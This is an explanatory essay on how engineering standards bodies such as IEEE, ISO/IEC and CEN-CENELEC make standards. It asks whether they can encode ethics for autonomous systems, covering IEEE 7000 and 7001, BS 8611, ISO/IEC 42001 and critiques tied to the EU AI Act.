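# Can engineering standards bodies write ethical requirements for autonomous systems?

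## How engineering standards are made and what it means to write ethics into one

An engineering standard is a published document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the method for testing a helmet. Standards bodies develop and publish these documents by agreement among the people who take part. Most standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires them. The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC, and the IEEE, a US-based professional association of engineers. The IEEE's Standards Association (IEEE SA) publishes the standards behind Wi-Fi.

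Since the mid-2010s, standards bodies have also tried to write ethical rules for autonomous systems, meaning robots and software that act without step-by-step human control. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016. In the same year, IEEE SA opened the project that became IEEE 7000, a standard for handling ethical concerns during system design. IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, came from the same programme. ISO and IEC followed in 2023 with ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its use of AI, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards to support the European Union's AI Act. The procedures behind all these documents were developed by engineers for things like screw threads and switchgear, and they limit the form a published ethical rule can take.

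### From proposal to publication

An IEEE standard begins when a standing committee of volunteers submits a project authorisation request, which gives the proposed standard's title, scope and purpose and the need for it. If the Standards Board of IEEE SA approves the request, a working group writes the draft. According to IEEE SA (2022), drafting takes six months to more than three years, and balloting takes another six months to more than a year. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a project has four years, after which the committee must request an extension or risk losing the project.

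Once the draft is ready, the committee invites interested people to join a balloting group, which votes on the text. A 60-day public review opens with the ballot, and anyone may buy the draft and send comments. The drafters must answer each comment, but public commenters have no vote. The drafters then revise the text and send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the voters, sometimes several times. Finally, the Standards Board reviews the record and publishes the standard, which stays active for ten years.

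IEEE 7000 took almost five years of drafting and voting, a year more than a project normally lasts. The project was approved on 30 June 2016, the Board approved the text on 16 June 2021, and the standard was published that September (IEEE SA, 2021).

ISO and IEC standards go through more drafts. The procedural half of the two bodies' joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) requires two-thirds of a committee's voting participants to approve a new proposal, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, to commit experts to the work. Those experts write a working draft. The national members then comment on a committee draft for at least eight weeks, vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks, and vote on a final draft over six weeks, when technical changes are no longer possible. ISO and IEC cancel any project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though a project can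 get one extension of up to a year.

The larger difference is in who the members are. ISO and IEC have countries as members, each represented by one national body (BSI for the United Kingdom), and only national bodies vote on the enquiry and final drafts. A national body usually appoints the experts in a working group, but they act in a personal capacity and do not represent it. CEN and CENELEC also have national members, and weight their votes so that large countries count for more (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). If a vote of the whole membership approves a European standard, every member must implement it, including those that voted against. While the work is under way, members may not publish a national standard that would prejudice the European one, a rule known as "standstill". For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* adds a second count restricted to "Blue-type"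 members, chiefly the national bodies of EU states, and this count decides the result if the two differ.

Countries do not vote in the IEEE. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* set out two ways to take part. In the individual method, people participate based on their own qualifications and experience. In the entity method, companies, government agencies and universities appoint representatives, who may act on instructions. An engineer can therefore join an IEEE project without going through a national body, but must be an IEEE SA member or pay a fee to vote in the final ballot. If the Standards Board finds that one party dominates a group, by default that party's votes are merged into one.

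| Body | Who votes on the final text | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC | National bodies | Two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National bodies | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the voting members' population |
| CENELEC | National bodies | A simple majority, and 71% of weighted votes |
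| IEEE SA | Individuals, or organisations | 75% of those voting yes or no, with 75% of ballots returned and abstentions below 30% |

### Consensus, and what happens to an objection

All these bodies describe their work as consensus, which ISO/IEC define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, reached through a process meant to take account of every party's views and reconcile their arguments. It does not mean unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus in the same words as ISO/IEC and unanimity as the absence of negative votes.

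In ISO and IEC committees, the leadership, above all the chair, decides case by case whether opposition is "sustained" and whether an interest is "important". ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The chair must try in good faith to resolve it, but may record it and carry on if that fails. The opponents can appeal.

The IEEE uses numerical thresholds to decide whether a draft standard has consensus. No interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the balloting group, although voters choose their own category. Suppose a group has 100 members. If 75 return their ballots and 22 of those abstain, 53 votes remain, and 40 approvals are enough to pass the draft. The threshold can be lower within working groups. The IEEE Switchgear Committee (2024), for instance, defines agreement as "at least a majority but not necessarily unanimity", provided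 that the group has considered all objections.

Objections must also take a certain form. ISO and IEC count a negative vote on a draft only if it comes with a technical comment. At the IEEE, a "no" without a comment does not count against the approval rate, and a "no" with a comment should state what changes would make it a "yes". If the drafters rule every comment behind a "no" out of scope, they may treat the vote as uncommented. IEEE appeals cover only procedure, and IEEE SA will not hear an appeal based solely on ethical considerations but redirects it to committees on ethics and conduct.

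These filters are sensible for a dispute over plug dimensions but less suited to a dispute over values. Someone who thinks a clause on human oversight is too weak can propose better wording, but an objector who thinks nobody should build the system has no wording to propose, so the objection could end up not being counted.

### "Shall", "should" and the kinds of standard

The verb in each provision of a standard shows whether it is obligatory. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature or the laws of a particular country. A firm can ignore every "should" in a standard, however good the advice, without breaking a requirement.

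The same rules require whatever follows a "shall" to be objectively verifiable, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Sufficiently fair" would fail for the same reason, so an ethical standard with real requirements must specify something an assessor can check.

That something may be a property of the product, a step in the work or the way an organisation runs itself:

- A performance standard sets a property or test result that the product must reach. ISO/IEC's own example is a table, which has to pass stated tests of stability and strength; whether it has four wooden legs is the maker's business.
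- A process standard prescribes steps. A kitchen that must log its refrigerator temperature twice a day is following a process rule, whatever the soup tastes like.
- A management-system standard covers how an organisation governs itself. A removal firm with a certificate for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, has procedures, records and internal audits. The sofa may still arrive scratched.

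ISO and IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible, because these leave designers free to find new solutions. Their standards usually specify tests on the finished product instead of rules about manufacturing, but for some products, such as pressure vessels, inspection of the manufacturing process may be necessary.

Drafters of AI standards tend to require procedures instead of setting performance levels. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard can demand risk management, documentation and logging but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose adding a second layer of standards with thresholds for each sector. Until that layer exists, a provider can satisfy a general AI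 standard largely by showing that it followed the required procedures, without meeting a common minimum for how well its system performs.

### Who checks, and why anyone complies

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and classifies it by who does the checking. The maker can check its own product (first party), a buyer or user can check it (second party), or an independent organisation can (third party). A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as first party. The methods include laboratory testing, inspection and audit. Certification is a written assurance from an independent body. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, an introduction for general readers, explains that ISO does not issue certificates, so a firm that advertises itself as "ISO certified" got its certificate from another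 organisation.

How much a check shows depends on what the clause requires. If a clause requires a firm to hold a meeting about ethical risks, an assessor can confirm that the meeting took place without judging whether the firm's decision was defensible. If a clause is unclear, the assessor cannot ask the IEEE Standards Association what it means, because the association does not offer interpretations of its standards.

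ISO/IEC state that a document "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it", but that legislation or a contract can. A law may require compliance with a standard or reward it. In the EU, for example, a product that complies with certain standards cited in the Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. A contract can make a standard compulsory for a supplier, as when a hospital writes one into a purchase order. Market pressure can also lead firms to comply without a legal duty, because a firm that lacks a certificate loses business if large customers or insurers expect one.

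### Three things that "encoding ethics" can mean

People who say that a standard encodes ethics may mean one of three things. The standard may set a procedure for considering values, which requires the developer to identify the people affected, ask what matters to them and record how the design responds. It may require a measurable property, such as a maximum gap in error rates between groups or a minimum level of explanation to the user. Or it may prohibit a use, such as autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention.

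A developer can faithfully follow a required procedure and still build something that many people find wrong. Requiring a measurable property constrains the product itself, but only in the respect the drafters chose to measure. A prohibition settles the moral question in advance, but it is the hardest of these three kinds of requirement to get through a consensus process, because the firms and governments that want the prohibited use are among the interests whose sustained opposition counts against consensus.

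The four main documents divide as follows:

- IEEE 7000 prescribes a procedure, "a set of processes" in the words of IEEE SA, for drawing out stakeholders' values and tracing them into the design.
- IEEE 7001 aims at a measurable property, with graded levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators.
- BS 8611 recommends a procedure for finding and reducing a robot's ethical hazards, and includes a broad principle against robots designed solely or primarily to kill or harm people.
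- ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes procedures for a whole organisation, through a management system for AI.

The standards therefore consist mostly of procedural requirements. The one passage that resembles a prohibition is in a guidance document and is worded as a recommendation ("should"). Even the procedures do not necessarily match what legislators want. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

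### The main views

Supporters of ethical standards hold that engineers can treat values much as they already treat safety, by identifying them early, turning them into requirements and checking the design against them. Critics reply that standards bodies have no authority to settle moral questions, and that their standards can make a product look acceptable whether or not anyone has changed it. A third camp expects standards to constrain behaviour only where a regulator or a buyer enforces them. Bisconti and Galisai are close to this position. They think a European standard's legal effect comes from its official citation, but also that the law needs standards, because a legal duty to manage risk stays a general principle until someone breaks it into tasks that an auditor can check.

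Part of the disagreement is about principle, which evidence will not settle. The rest depends on questions that evidence can address. Can drafters turn a contested value into a requirement that two independent assessors would judge the same way? Who writes the standards, and whose agreement counts? How did earlier disputes over values end when they reached a standards committee? Do governments put these standards into their purchasing contracts, and do the organisations that adopt them behave differently afterwards?

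## The view that ethics can be built into the engineering process

The engineers and scholars who built the IEEE 7000 series believe that products neglect ethics largely because ethics has had no place in the engineering process. Companies follow established methods for deciding what a system must do and checking that it does it. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) argue in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that no comparable method existed for values, so even a team that cared about privacy or fairness had no reliable way to design for them.

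Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems at Vienna University of Economics and Business, helped start IEEE 7000, wrote its first draft in 2017 and served as vice-chair of its working group. Ali Hessami, a systems engineer specialising in safety, chaired the group. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, chaired the group behind IEEE 7001 and helped to write BS 8611. Konstantinos Karachalios promoted the whole programme as managing director of IEEE SA.

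### From *Ethically Aligned Design* to standards

The series came out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which IEEE SA started in 2016. Volunteers on its committees wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations on subjects such as personal data and wellbeing, with one chapter on autonomous weapons. IEEE released drafts for comment in December 2016 and December 2017, and a first edition in 2019.

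*Ethically Aligned Design* is not binding, and much of it is too general for an engineer to apply directly. The initiative therefore encouraged its members to propose standards projects on the problems they had identified. The IEEE approved the first of these, the future IEEE 7000, six months before the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared, so the principles and the standards developed at the same time. More than a dozen projects followed, on subjects including transparency, data privacy and algorithmic bias.

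In Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), Spiekermann recalls that the IEEE 7000 group also used her own textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*, as its starting point. The book drew on value sensitive design, a research tradition from the 1990s that studies how technology affects human values. The group set out to solve what its members called "the two-domain problem": managers plan innovation in one process and engineers build in another, and ethical requirements have to end up in the same product plan as functional ones. Early on, the group decided that the standard should not be mainly about "better AI" or ethical algorithms, because that would have made it too narrow.

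### The case for a process

By 2022, more than 80 institutions had published lists of principles for digital technology. Spiekermann and Winkler think that products would improve if engineers consistently implemented the five most common principles (transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy). But they argue that a general list misses much of what matters in a particular product. They compare two voice assistants' replies to a user who said "I am so sad." In 2017, Amazon's Alexa in the United States said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian assistant from Yandex replied that no one had said life was a fun event. The first answer promotes compassion and the second toughness, and neither value is on the standard lists. Whoever chose these answers may not have noticed that they were making an ethical choice.

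A process would make the team notice ethical issues. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) observe that technology companies already work through defined activities and roles, and will take up ethics only if it comes in the same form. When IEEE (2021) launched the standard, Karachalios said that users can be unaware of the ethical issues in the products they use, so manufacturers have to examine those issues at the outset.

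Winfield argues that ethical standards are less new than they seem. He has written that every standard embodies some principle, even if nobody states it. A safety standard for robots rests on the principle that products should not hurt people, and few people object to engineers writing it. On this view, a standard on transparency or psychological harm only makes the principle explicit.

The supporters also think that many apparent conflicts between values are failures of design. In *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, Spiekermann (2023) gives the example of airport body scanners. Early models showed security staff the passenger's naked body, and airports seemed to have to choose between privacy and security until manufacturers replaced the image with a stick figure. Passengers still had to stand with their hands up like suspects, so a European competitor built a scanner that let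 them keep their hands down. Spiekermann infers that values such as dignity, which no one had put on the policy agenda, can determine which company wins a market. The example illustrates the point well, but she chose it with hindsight, and none of these manufacturers was following IEEE 7000.

### What a team has to do under IEEE 7000

The standard IEEE published in 2021 divides the work into four successive processes and a fifth that runs alongside them. Under the standard, a "Value Lead" guides the project team and needs some training in moral philosophy as well as a grasp of system development. Managers and engineers share responsibility for ethics, so the Value Lead is explicitly not "the person in charge of ethics". *Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)*, a guide for software teams, lists other roles, including a Top Management Champion, a Risk Lead and a Transparency Manager.

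The work begins with context exploration. The team writes a concept of operations, a broad outline of how the system will work and where people will use it. It identifies direct stakeholders, who use or buy the system, and indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects even if they never use it. It also studies whether the project is feasible and how much control the organisation has over the outside services the system depends on. For example, if a cloud provider leaks health data, patients will blame the clinic whose app they used.

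In the next process, stakeholders say what they hope and fear from the system. The team prompts them with questions from three ethical theories:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. Which values would the system promote or harm if people used it on a large scale?
- Virtue ethics is concerned with character. What would long-term use do to the people affected, for example to their patience or honesty?
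- Duty ethics, associated with Immanuel Kant, is concerned with principles that everyone should follow. Which of the values at stake are so important that society should preserve them?

If the system is meant for a culture with its own ethical tradition, the team should add a question from that tradition. This partly answers the complaint that all three theories are Western. In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler add that ideas of good character and duty exist in most cultures, and point to the *junzi*, the exemplary person of Confucian ethics.

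The Value Lead sorts the worries and wishes in the stakeholders' answers using terms derived from the German philosopher Max Scheler. A "core value" is central in the system's context, such as privacy. A "value demonstrator" is a way the core value is realized or undermined, such as anonymity or a data leak. A "value disposition" is a feature of the system that helps or hinders a value, such as encryption. Engineers can build only dispositions. For example, they can install encryption and then see whether people's privacy improves. Since stakeholders seldom think of everything, the team also uses the law and the philosophical literature to fill gaps.

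Top management then ranks the core values. Spiekermann and Winkler quote seven criteria from the standard, including that stakeholders agree the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, that the organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end, and that leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their personal maxims. The team checks the result against legal expectations and international ethical guidelines, and records a list of value priorities.

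In the third process, the team turns each priority into an ethical value requirement, an organisational or technical requirement that serves a value the stakeholders or the team's own analysis found relevant. For informed consent, the requirement might be that users can agree to data processing based on information they can access instantly and a layperson can understand. The team records these requirements in a "Value Register", if possible with testable thresholds, and derives detailed system requirements from them.

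In the next stage, risk-based design, the team asks what could stop each ethical value requirement from being fulfilled and chooses a control against each threat. A control can be a technical feature or a company policy. For instance, a shop that promises customers quick help through an app has to hire enough staff to answer the calls. If the stakes are high, as with health or security, the team also estimates the likelihood and damage of each threat and records the risk that remains.

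Throughout the process, transparency management requires the organisation to keep its information in order and communicate openly with the relevant stakeholders. The Value Register links every value to its requirements, threats and controls through a numbered chain, so an auditor can trace a line in the product specification back to the concern that prompted it. The auditor can also check whether the engineers forgot a value that management ranked highly.

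The standard is narrower than its title suggests. It gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness. IEEE says the standard is better suited to systems with a known context, such as a care robot for a nursing home or a chatbot for medical advice, than to generic products such as a computer chip. By that reasoning, it is poorly suited to a general-purpose language model, because the developer cannot list the people and places the model will affect.

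ISO and IEC soon adopted the text as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 under a fast-track procedure for standards from partner organisations, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). The procedure skips the working and committee drafts that an ISO/IEC text normally goes through. Voting on the final draft ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022, and publication followed in November. Individual volunteers had written and balloted the text in the IEEE, so it became an international standard without national bodies helping to draft it.

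### A worked example: the night robot

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a robot to patrol a care home at night and look for residents who have fallen. Under the concept of operations, the robot will enter bedrooms and bathrooms, where people may be undressed, confused or asleep. In the workshops, several residents say they dread being watched, so the Value Lead records dignity as a core value, and management ranks it first.

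| Stage | Entry for the care-home robot |
|---|---|
| Core value | Dignity |
| Value demonstrator | Nobody sees a resident undressed without need |
| Ethical value requirement | Staff can see an identifiable image of a resident only after a fall alarm, and only if the resident agreed to this beforehand |
| Threat | A bored night worker opens the camera feed |
| System requirement | The robot analyses images on board and transmits only a stick figure, unless its fall alarm has sounded and the resident's consent is on file. It logs every image it releases |
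| Organisational control | The home's manager reviews the log every month |
| Check | Testers act out 200 scenes of washing and dressing, and 50 falls without consent on file. The robot passes if it transmits no identifiable image in any of them |

As its supporters promise, the chain turns a value too abstract for engineers to build into a test that the robot can fail. If the manufacturer later adds a live video feed, anyone with the register can see which commitment it has broken.

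But each step down the table involves a decision that the standard leaves to the team. A robot that passes all 200 washing scenes could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a home where 40 residents dress and undress once a day, that rate would allow roughly one unwanted picture a day. A stricter manufacturer would run thousands of scenes. The test also covers only the part of dignity that the team wrote down. A resident may find it humiliating to have a machine come into the bedroom at all, whatever it transmits.

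### Graded transparency and a list of hazards

IEEE 7001 takes a different route. Its drafters chose one value, transparency, and defined it in advance for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group there is a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. For users of the night robot, the levels would work out roughly as follows:

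1. Staff get a manual that explains how the robot behaves in typical situations.
2. They can practise with interactive training material.
3. They can ask the robot why it has just done something, and get a brief answer at once.
4. They can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the person and the situation.

An investigator needs other things, such as a recording of the robot's sensor readings and decisions before an accident. A robot can therefore score high for investigators and low for residents. An assessor only has to check whether the feature is there, which is easier than judging whether a team has understood dignity. But IEEE 7001 covers only transparency, so a robot that films someone in the shower could still reach level 5 if it can explain exactly why it is filming. The standard also doesn't set one level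 for all systems, so a customer or regulator who wants level 3 has to specify it.

BS 8611 works more like a safety engineer's checklist. Safety engineers list physical hazards such as crushing or electric shock, estimate the risk and reduce it. BS 8611 extends this method to "ethical harm", which covers damage to psychological wellbeing, society and the environment. It lists some twenty hazards, among them deception, loss of privacy, addiction to a robot and loss of jobs, and suggests ways to reduce each one and verify the result. For the night robot, the list would prompt the team to consider whether a resident with dementia might mistake the machine for a person.

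This approach conflicts with Spiekermann's. She and Winkler want the Value Lead to keep existing lists away from the team at first, because people who have read a list tend to find what is on it. They report an exercise in which students at their university analysed a system that tracks customers inside a fashion shop for older people. A group that had read a list of principles named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group read no list but went to the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that the system's most important value was helpfulness. The comparison is weak evidence against lists, because the groups also differed in whether they had met customers. It also shows how a list can help, since a team guided only by the customers' wishes might have put privacy second, and under IEEE 7000 the later check against laws and guidelines should bring privacy back up.

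### What the pilots found

In the best-documented pilot, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) applied a draft of the standard to a start-up that planned to let patients consult a doctor by video and then refer them to a highly rated specialist. The company's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The team named 20 stakeholders, including students who might want a sick note on exam day and young doctors with too few ratings to be recommended. Representatives of these stakeholders came up with 253 potential positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. They had the most ideas when asked about consequences and the most original ones when asked about character, for instance that doctors who rate one another might become greedy or dishonest.

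The value expert needed several days to sort the 467 entries into 14 core values. According to the business analysis, the company could best build its mission around either equality among patients or the growth of doctors' knowledge. Its chief executive chose equality, which had technical consequences. For example, if doctors should not treat uninsured patients worse, their screen should not show a patient's insurance status.

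Spiekermann reports that in research on three products at the same institute, conventional product plans contained four to seven values and almost no negative effects. Participants who used the ethical questions found 16 to 19 values each, including about ten risks. At the launch of the standard, she cited the ten risks per person as evidence of "fewer project risks and exponential innovation". The studies don't support so strong a claim, because people who are asked three questions about values can be expected to name more values than people who are planning features, and a long list of ideas doesn't by itself make a better product. In at least one of the exercises, on a telemedicine start-up, the participants were students of innovation management.

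Practitioners have also provided some evidence. UNICEF tried the method on Yoma, its digital platform for young people. In a debriefing interview, the platform's chief technology officer estimated that it would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and said they would "definitely use it again". In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes workshops for a private education provider that was developing a business system with an AI assistant. The consultancy credits the workshops with uncovering risks early and building trust with the works council, but gives no measurements. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), researchers applied the method to conversations with an existing career-counselling chatbot to work out which values the chatbot undermined.

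Almost all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Spiekermann helped found the project and has written two books on the method. Winkler was her doctoral student and a member of the working group, and both voted in the ballot on the standard. The consultancy offers IEEE 7000 as part of its services, and IEEE published the consultancy's account. They disclose these roles, and inventors normally test a method first, but independent replication would be stronger evidence.

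There is also no controlled comparison of the frameworks. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, points out that nobody had developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks, which a proper test would require. As a less demanding substitute, he proposes rating the requirements that each framework produces before anyone builds the product. The pilots show that teams can carry out the early steps and, in doing so, identify concerns that a business plan leaves out. They do not show whether organisations that adopt the standard go on to behave differently.

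### Following every step and still building the wrong thing

The robot's manufacturer could complete all five processes, and an assessor who checked the records would find nothing missing. The care home could then use the robot to halve its night staff. Residents' families could find that cruel, even though the register shows that management considered human company and ranked it ninth.

IEEE concedes in IEEE 7000 that following the standard "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the "moral capabilities and choices" of the people who use the standard. Its processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical". Spiekermann likewise explains that "ethical" in IEEE 7000 means compatible with the values of the communities where the system will be used. If those communities disagree, or if the most vocal stakeholders are wrong, the standard provides no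 independent way to judge what is ethical.

Its defenders reply that this is the right division of labour, because engineers should not settle moral questions for everybody else, and a fixed list of right answers would suit neither a Viennese clinic nor a Kenyan school. A process can make it harder to overlook a harm, and harder to deny afterwards that anyone had raised it. The families in the example could point to the item ranked ninth and ask who put it there. That is a real gain if they can see the ranking. According to IEEE, the standard "allows" organisations to make their value choices transparent to users, auditors and government agencies, which is weaker than requiring them to publish the register.

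Defenders can also say that a team using the standard may decide not to build the system. The standard's opening clause lists "taking investment decisions" as something it helps organisations do once they understand a system's consequences for values. The first ranking criterion is that stakeholders agree the system is good for society, which gives a conscientious team grounds to stop if stakeholders do not agree. But the opening clause sets no ethical test that a project must pass before it goes ahead, and it leaves the decision to the organisation.

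Under the second principle of Spiekermann's own method, organisations should "actively consider not investing in a system" if there are ethical grounds against it. Her example is a university that wanted an outside AI service to score applicants' motivation letters. The project lead could find out almost nothing about how the service worked, except that its developers had trained it on Twitter posts. In her view, a responsible organisation would either gain real influence over such a service or decline to use it. As far as she knows, the university dropped the idea, though she does not suggest that IEEE 7000 was the reason.

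Whether a team can withdraw from a project depends on who holds power in the organisation. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a designer at a large software company who learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague drafted a letter of protest, and her immediate manager was supportive. But a senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to serve the client. Most ethics tools only help people notice problems and speak up, which the designer had already done.

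IEEE 7000 partly addresses this problem by bringing ethical concerns to top management as a formal item of work rather than in private letters. But it leaves the ranking to the people with the strongest financial reasons to continue. In the telemedicine pilot, Spiekermann and Winkler found that management had little interest in changing the company's mission once the business purpose was fixed. They recommend starting as early as possible and say investors must be willing to fund what is good for stakeholders, which "not every capital provider is likely to embrace".

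## The view that standards bodies lack authority over values or serve as cover

Critics of ethical standards make two complaints, sometimes in the same article. The first is that standards bodies have too much power, because how much bias or risk people should have to accept is a political question, and the private committees that settle it do not answer to voters. The second is that they have too little, because voluntary ethics documents change nothing and help the firms that adopt them avoid binding rules. These complaints are based on different evidence and would require nearly opposite remedies.

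### The argument from democratic authority

The complaint that standards bodies have too much power is mostly about Europe, because the EU gives some standards legal force. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) made this complaint while the AI Act was still a proposal.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius start from the premise that harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, are voluntary mainly in a formal sense. A firm that makes children's chemistry sets can satisfy EU toy law by following the standard EN 71-4, and the AI Act uses the same mechanism. A provider of high-risk AI may interpret the Act's "essential requirements" for itself, but following the standard is cheaper and safer. They conclude that the standards committees will arguably be the Act's real rule-makers.

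Later court decisions support this premise. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) reports that the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing four standards that the Commission had refused to release. Following a cited standard also shifts the burden of proof on conformity to public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For certain high-risk systems, a provider that applies harmonised standards can assess its own conformity without an outside assessor.

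The next premise is that writing a standard means choosing between values. This is true even of safety standards. For example, a limit on the surface temperature of household appliances is partly a decision about how many burns are acceptable. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) interviewed a consumer representative for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. According to the interviewee, when a committee wrote an international standard on these temperatures, industry representatives preferred to codify existing norms.

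Galvagna argues that the AI Act leaves far more of these choices open than earlier product laws did. In EU doctrine, legislators decide what result a product must achieve and standards bodies work out the technical means. The EU institutions give the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard as one example of a choice for legislators, and the law on watercraft accordingly sets noise limits in decibels. The proposed AI Act required only that the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights be "acceptable" and the level of accuracy "appropriate". Discrimination has no agreed unit, so somebody has to choose how to measure it as well as what limit to set.

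Gornet and Maxwell use error rates in face recognition to show how political the choice of measure can be. Suppose a system wrongly matches 1 per cent of people in each of four groups and 6 per cent in a fifth. Its average across the groups is 2 per cent, the same as for a system that wrongly matches 2 per cent of people in every group. A standard based on the average would rate the two systems as equal, while one based on the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups would rate the first as worse.

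The last premise is that nobody holds the drafters to account for such choices. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that harmonised standards go through no democratic debate before adoption and that the Official Journal does not print their full text. A copy usually costs a few hundred euros. People affected by AI systems seldom have a representative on the committee, and the European Parliament has no binding veto.

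Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that the AI Act could "plant a constitutional bomb" under this system. A doctrine from the *Meroni* cases of 1958 bars EU institutions from handing rule-making discretion to private bodies. The system has therefore relied on treating standards as private technical documents outside the courts' reach. The more the courts treat standards as law, the harder it becomes to deny that private bodies are making law. The Court did not reach that conclusion in the cases Gornet and Maxwell review. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, suggested avoiding it by regarding the Commission as adopting a harmonised standard and the standards bodies as preparing the draft.

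Gornet and Maxwell also argue that only a judge can decide whether a system has violated someone's rights, because the answer depends on the context. Better representation would not resolve this objection. A maximum score for unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and a provider that met it could declare its product "fair enough". They would let standards define how to manage risks and how to calculate different measures of fairness, but not which measure applies to a given use, what score is good enough, or how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

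*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), an opinion piece on the AI Act's rules about bias, describes a dilemma for standards committees. A committee can settle the contested questions itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or it can seek a consensus that may not exist among parties with diverging interests. Davis and Schmidt see a risk that the standards will be either too vague to give useful guidance or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems, though in July 2025 they thought there was still time to correct course. The two documents on data and bias that the European committee had approved by then avoided the issue.

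Galvagna found the same avoidance in interviews with experts on JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee that is drafting the AI Act standards. She spoke to only a few of them, and little about the committee's work was public. If she is right, legislators expect the standards to define "acceptable", but the standards leave each provider to decide for itself, which she calls a regulatory gap.

The European Commission's criteria for reviewing draft standards may widen this gap. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that two of its criteria are that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting the legal requirements. It is hard to see how a drafter could meet both where the law uses the word "acceptable".

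### Who else could write the rules

Defenders of the system reply that legislatures cannot write technical detail. Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to essential requirements and left the rest to standards, because its legislative process was too slow for industry. Davis and Schmidt grant that this arrangement has clear benefits, including expertise and legal certainty.

This is a good argument for delegating test methods but a weaker one for delegating limits. A parliament that can set a noise limit for boats could also set a maximum gap in error rates for hiring software. Setting a separate limit for each use and revising the figures as the technology changed would be a real burden, but it would require time and political will more than engineering knowledge.

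The conference paper *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that it is not wrong in itself for democracies to delegate to experts, and gives central banking as a precedent. It judges delegation by whether the experts are free of vested interests, reason soundly from inclusive expertise, and strike the right balance between technical authority and democratic accountability. JTC 21 compares poorly with central banks because central bank governors are public figures whom legislators can question, whereas the Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's membership list does not show whom the experts work for.

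Another reply, that elected bodies keep a veto, is only partly true. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, the Parliament or a member state may object to it, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission, which is not directly elected, has the real veto, because a harmonised standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It does use this power. Besides ruling ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality-management rules, it had about a dozen officials review all the draft AI standards in February 2025, and they found problems with, among other things, the level of detail. But the Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows proper procedure and matches the law.

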